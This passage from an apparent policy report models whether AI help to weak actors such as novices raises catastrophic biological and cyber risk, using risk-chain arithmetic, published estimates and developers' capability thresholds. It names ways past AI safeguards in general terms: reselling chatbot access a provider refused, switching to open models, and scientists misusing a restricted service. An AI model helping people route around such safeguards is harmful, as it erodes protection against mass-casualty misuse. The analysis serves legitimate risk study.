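Better trials will take time. The one by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and developers launched four new frontier models while it ran. METR proposes a large trial about every six months to check the results of quicker tests. If such a trial finds a danger in a closed model, the developer can still tighten its safeguards, though developing new ones can take months. The proposal explicitly excludes irreversible releases, which include open models. For those, a trial would have to finish before publication,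 or at least before open models caught up with the closed model used in the trial. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models without waiting for proof from such a trial, because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted biological weapons.

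## Whether the least capable actors matter for catastrophic risk

A novice acting alone is very unlikely to succeed at a biological attack, but novices vastly outnumber trained biologists, cults and governments. If enough of them tried, one might succeed, so a restriction that deterred only novices could still prevent a catastrophe. The chance that one succeeds depends mainly on how many difficult steps an attack requires and how many of those steps AI makes easier.

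### The risk chain model

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model to compare weak and strong actors. An actor must complete N steps to get from the first intention to a biological event, and failing any step ends the attempt. The chance of passing a step rises with the actor's power (roughly, skill and resources) along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest to near certainty for the most powerful. The number of actors falls steeply as power increases, following a power law.

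The model treats the steps as independent, meaning that an actor who passes one is no more likely to pass the next than any other actor of equal power. For actors of the same power facing equally hard steps, this gives:

expected successes = number of actors × (chance of passing one step)^N

An attack takes several steps, and a strong actor's advantage compounds with each one. Sandberg and Nelson found that a successful attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more common. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source because there are so many of them. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits what actors can do.

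The figures in this table are invented to show how the model works. Each one is the average number of successes if every actor tried once.

| | 10,000 weak actors | 100 groups | 5 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing each step | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Successes with ten steps | 0.06 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Successes with five steps | 24 | 17 | 3.9 |
| Successes with three steps | 270 | 34 | 4.3 |
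| Successes with ten steps if AI raises the weak actors' chance to 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The weak actors outnumber states 2,000 to one. They account for about 1 percent of the successes when there are ten steps and 87 percent when there are three.

AI can have the same effect as shortening the chain. Raising the weak actors' chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5 on each of the ten steps makes each actor about 165 times as likely to complete the chain, because (0.5 ÷ 0.3)^10 ≈ 165. The same help on only five steps would make each actor about 13 times as likely to complete it, and help on one step would make each less than twice as likely. An experiment that covers one or two steps is therefore poor evidence about the whole chain.

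Help for stronger actors matters too. If AI raised the groups' chance from 0.7 to 0.8, their expected successes would rise from 2.8 to 10.7. That adds almost as many successes as the much larger improvement among the weak actors.

A step that AI can't help with greatly reduces the expected number of successes only if it is very hard. If AI raised each weak actor's chance of passing to 0.5 on each of nine steps but left it at 0.3 on the tenth, the group of 10,000 would still average 5.9 successes. But if only one weak actor in a million could pass the tenth step, the group would average at most 0.01 successes, even if AI made the other nine steps certain.

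### Who would try

Few actors want to attack, and the share probably differs between the groups, but the table assumes that all of them do. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, considers states unlikely to launch large biological attacks soon, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It is more worried about the intent of lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups, some of whom have already tried.

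Suppose that one weak actor in 100, one group in 20 and one state in 100 wanted to attack. If an attack took ten steps and AI gave no help, the expected number of successes would be 0.0006 for weak actors, 0.14 for groups and 0.03 for states, so groups would be the main danger. If AI then raised weak actors' chance of completing each step to 0.5, their expected successes would rise to 0.10, close to the groups' 0.14.

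Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, replaced invented figures with estimates for one kind of attack, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. He drew on past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. He then asked what would happen if AI passed two thresholds: enabling another 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helping people write attack plans that experts judged satisfactory.

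The last two rows of the table below are products of his central estimates. They leave out the chance that the police or other defences stop the attacker.

| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | STEM bachelor's degree | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus, without / with the AI | 20% / 40% | 1% / 11% | 0.1% / 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million able people, without / with the AI | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
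| Attempts per year by able people, without the AI | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Attempts per year by able people, with the AI | 0.018 | 0.132 | 0.040 |

People with biology doctorates are less than 0.1 percent of the population in the table, but they make about half of the attempts without the AI. Their share falls to about a tenth with it, and most of the danger then comes from people with a general scientific education. This is the same shift as in the invented example, but at realistic levels of intent.

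Righetti accounted for some attackers being stopped and assumed that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic. He estimated that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent without AI to 1.0 percent with it, and that expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work, and their median estimates were 0.1 and 0.6 percent. These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's range with AI is 0.15 to 13 percent, so its lower end equals his central estimate without AI.

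These estimates are for a future AI that passes both thresholds. The mid-2025 laboratory trial found no gain close to ten percentage points in the share of novices who finished its core tasks, so the models of that time probably fell short. Today's models are much stronger. Righetti also left out states and larger groups, so we can't tell from his figures whether lone attackers are more dangerous than an organization like Aum Shinrikyo.

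Successful attacks also vary widely in size. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses an earlier estimate that a biological or chemical attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. If this holds, attacks in each tenfold size range cause about three times as many expected deaths as those in the range below, so rare, very large attacks account for most of the expected harm. Actors who often carry out small attacks could therefore matter less than those who rarely succeed but kill far more people when they do. However, the pattern may not hold for attacks far larger than any on record.

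### The case that restrictions stop harmless people

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that weak actors can't cause a global biological catastrophe because the testing it would require is too hard for them. He thinks an engineered agent would have to spread by itself and be new to defenders, but then its designer wouldn't know how it spreads either. Its spread depends mostly on the people, animals or ecosystem it moves through, so nobody can predict it from the agent's genes. The designer would have to test the agent repeatedly under realistic conditions, which is slow, expensive and likely to attract attention.

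Montague argues that AI would not remove the need for testing, because even an extremely intelligent system could not produce the missing data about the outside world by reasoning. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. If so, individuals and very small groups were never a serious threat. Any organization able to do the testing could easily get around controls on tools and materials. States could do the testing but mostly avoid biological weapons, since they have easier ways to make war. That leaves ideological organizations about the size of Aum Shinrikyo, and Montague recommends that intelligence agencies look for their testing programs.

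Montague wrote mainly about controls on biological tools, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders, but the argument applies equally to AI. It implies that restricting AI services blocks people who could not have succeeded anyway, while capable groups find other means.

He says Sandberg and Nelson argued that weak actors collectively pose most of the danger, but in their abstract they expect the attacker to be powerful unless the chain of steps is short. His conclusion is thus closer to theirs than he suggests, and their finding about the hardest step supports his reasoning.

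Montague's argument is weakest on the size of the obstacle. He explains why testing is difficult but gives no measurement to support the factor of thousands or millions on which his conclusion depends. His argument also covers only new agents. He accepts that an attacker could avoid the testing by using a known agent, but expects existing vaccines, treatments and experience to reduce the harm. These defenses may keep an outbreak from becoming a global catastrophe without preventing mass casualties. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths if a lone attacker's epidemic takes off. The two writers therefore disagree partly because they are considering different levels of harm.

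Past warnings about amateurs have also proved premature. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* traces the fear of garage bioterrorists to articles from the 2000s, including one from 2003 that called the home molecular laboratory "not far off". It treats as a myth the idea that amateur biology would give terrorists the knowledge and equipment they need. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni thinks the current alarm about homemade AI pandemics distracts people from more obvious threats.

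### The case for deterring novices

Those who think novices matter can accept that they are harmless today but worry that AI will change this. Novices are by far the largest class of actor. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its safety policy that a model able to help people with basic technical training make such weapons could greatly increase the number of people capable of causing mass harm, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve equally. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* similarly warns that popular language models could soon greatly lower the information barriers that hold back would-be attackers.

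*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. Bioterrorism has been extremely rare and has done little damage, which the essay attributes mostly to the limits of the technology. It therefore favours measures that keep the means from people with few resources, including AI safeguards and DNA screening.

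The historical record is consistent with both this explanation and the sceptics' view that hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack, since few attacks would have occurred in either case. Righetti's estimates imply that fewer than one in a million people with the skill are willing to attack, yet the danger still rises sevenfold when enough people gain the skill. So the danger can rise without "large numbers" of people wanting a catastrophe, provided that AI does make millions of people capable of causing one.

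The *International AI Safety Report* does not identify either class of actor as the main danger. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave society exposed. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 without proof of uplift acted early. That choice is easier to defend for a closed model, because its provider can loosen the safeguards if later evidence is reassuring.

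### Developers' novice and expert thresholds

The leading developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protection. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate thresholds for people with basic training and for well-resourced teams. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High thresholds, and OpenAI stated the Critical threshold for hacking when it assessed a newer model in 2026.

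| Threshold | Who would use the model | What it would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons that are not novel | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as a STEM degree | Making or obtaining, and then using, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top programs | Developing and using a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists |
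| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI High, hacking | Not specified | Removing the limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI Critical, hacking | Not specified | Attacking many hardened critical systems through unknown flaws without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

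A "novice" in these policies has some technical education, unlike the forum member who cannot install a model. The policies are mainly about the middle column of Righetti's table, people who could follow a scientific explanation but have never done the work. OpenAI's policy compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares it with the best AI models of 2023. Neither baseline includes today's open models, so a closed model could cross a threshold without adding anything to what an attacker can already download.

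Anthropic promises filters for models that could help novices, with exemptions only for trusted users and continuing tests for ways around the filters. Against well-resourced teams, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of request. But it thinks the whole industry would need a higher standard, at which even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably or to steal the model. Anthropic says it can't commit to that standard on its own.

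Anthropic and OpenAI do not treat novices as the only danger. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programs, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons (Anthropic, 2026). NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI considers whether its ChatGPT Agent could contribute to a biological threat by teaching beginners or by making experts faster or more effective.

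Still, Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that companies and their advisers focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglect states and terrorist groups. Nelson co-developed the risk chain model. They also note that making a chemical weapon takes different steps from making a virus, so a model's results on virus tests can't be used to judge the risk from other weapons. Attacks with chemicals or improvised explosives could still kill many people and may require fewer steps, which would make them easier for weak actors than causing a pandemic.

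A case from September 2026 supports the concern about trained people. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. This does not establish that they wanted a weapon, but they were scientists rather than novices, and they used a restricted service when they could have run an open model. The case counts against the view that capable people always get around restrictions, at least while closed models are better or more convenient.

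### What each position depends on

The formula treats all weak actors as equally weak and their steps as independent. But skill varies between people, and someone who is good at planning an experiment is more likely to be good at carrying it out. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 weak actors in the invented example have a 0.8 chance of passing each step and the rest have slightly under 0.3, so that the average is still 0.3. Over ten steps, the expected number of successes rises from 0.06 to about 10.8, nearly all of them from those 100 actors.

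Results for the average novice can be reassuring even if a small minority of novices is dangerous. The one high score in Reflection AI's trial may have been a sign of such a minority. If most of the danger comes from these people, restrictions have to deter the most capable and persistent of those who look like novices, who are also the most likely to learn how to run an open model. That is a reason to worry more about individuals, but it weakens the case for restricting frontier services.

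The value of a restriction also depends on how long it lasts. Righetti's estimates imply that an AI past his thresholds would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If only closed models had passed those thresholds, and restrictions blocked all the harmful help for six months until an open model caught up, the restrictions would avert about 6,000 expected deaths. Six months is an assumption, since nobody has established how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. If the added risk then continued at the same level, the delay would avert only a twentieth of the added deaths expected over ten years. The delay would help far more if governments used the time to improve defences that work whichever model the attacker has, such as DNA screening and faster vaccines.

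Some attackers would also wait for a better open model. NTI reports OpenAI's finding that turning a model's help into a weapon would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions. Someone prepared to spend that long might wait another six months. On a restricted service, that much questioning would also give the provider many chances to notice the attacker.

Developers know that their rivals' choices limit what their own restrictions can achieve. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

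*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that a developer should publish an advanced model only with credible evidence that it can manage the risks, because nobody can recall published weights. If the danger lies in making millions of people capable, the decision whether to publish matters more than any restriction on a closed service.

Suppliers could undermine both positions. Montague observes that a group that gets an agent from someone else is only as capable as its supplier. Buying a finished weapon would spare a weak actor most of the steps, like cutting the chain in the invented example from ten steps to three. Weak actors would then matter a great deal, but restricting AI would do little to stop them unless it also stopped the supplier.

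Criminals already sell AI access and hacking tools to customers who couldn't set them up alone. A similar market for biological weapons is much less likely, because the seller would gain little from repeat business, would risk a far more determined police response, and might catch the disease. But a person who resells chatbot access doesn't need to know what the buyer wants it for. Buyers can therefore get advice through resellers that a provider refused to give, though they still have to do the laboratory work themselves.

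### Many small cyberattacks

Cyberattacks need separate treatment because weak actors can together cause serious harm even if none of them wants a catastrophe. Many people want to steal money and attack constantly, whereas few want to start an epidemic. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack as arguably the most pressing danger from AI today. It notes that in 2021 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, expressed concern about cyberattacks on financial institutions.

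Attackers can also repeat a computer attack with little effort. In the invented example, a weak actor who faces ten steps succeeds about once in 170,000 attempts. If software let each of the 10,000 weak actors try 1,000 times against different targets, they would average 59 successes in total instead of 0.06. A biological attacker can't do this, because each attempt takes materials and months of work and may lead to an arrest.

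Many successful attacks don't necessarily amount to a catastrophe. A thousand thefts from a thousand companies are expensive, but they don't cut off the electricity. Small attacks could cause a lasting failure of essential services in two main ways.

One way the least capable actors could contribute to a catastrophe is by overwhelming the people who repair the damage. Suppose a country's specialists can restore 50 organizations a week. They can keep up with 40 serious attacks a week, but at 60 the queue grows by ten every week, and after ten weeks 100 organizations are waiting, perhaps including hospitals and water companies. If restrictions then deterred a fifth of the attacks, the number would fall to 48 a week and the queue would start to shrink. In this case, deterring opportunists protects essential services even if no opportunist could have disabled a power grid.

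The other is a cascade, in which one break-in spreads through a supplier or a piece of software that many organizations share, as in the attack on ConnectWise. Those intruders worked for a state, but a less capable attacker could find a neglected way into a similar company. They might lock or delete far more than they intended, because they would not understand what depended on the company's systems.

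Both routes remain mostly hypothetical. In the documented AI-driven attacks of autumn 2026, intruders mainly stole data and credentials, which can be very harmful without stopping a service. Organizations can often recover from backups, and one software fix can protect millions of computers, whereas a new vaccine takes months or longer to reach everybody. Small attacks would cause a lasting failure only if they kept arriving faster than defenders could repair the damage and fix the flaws.

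Under OpenAI's hacking thresholds, a High model lets people carry out far more attacks, so a weak actor who uses one adds to the number of attacks. The same person might cause a catastrophe alone with a Critical model, which can defeat hardened critical systems. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and by its measure earlier models had not reached Critical.

Open models can already attack poorly defended organizations, so frontier restrictions now protect hardened systems more than poorly defended ones. A restriction could stop an unskilled person from carrying out an attack on a hardened system that until recently required a state, as long as no open model can do it.
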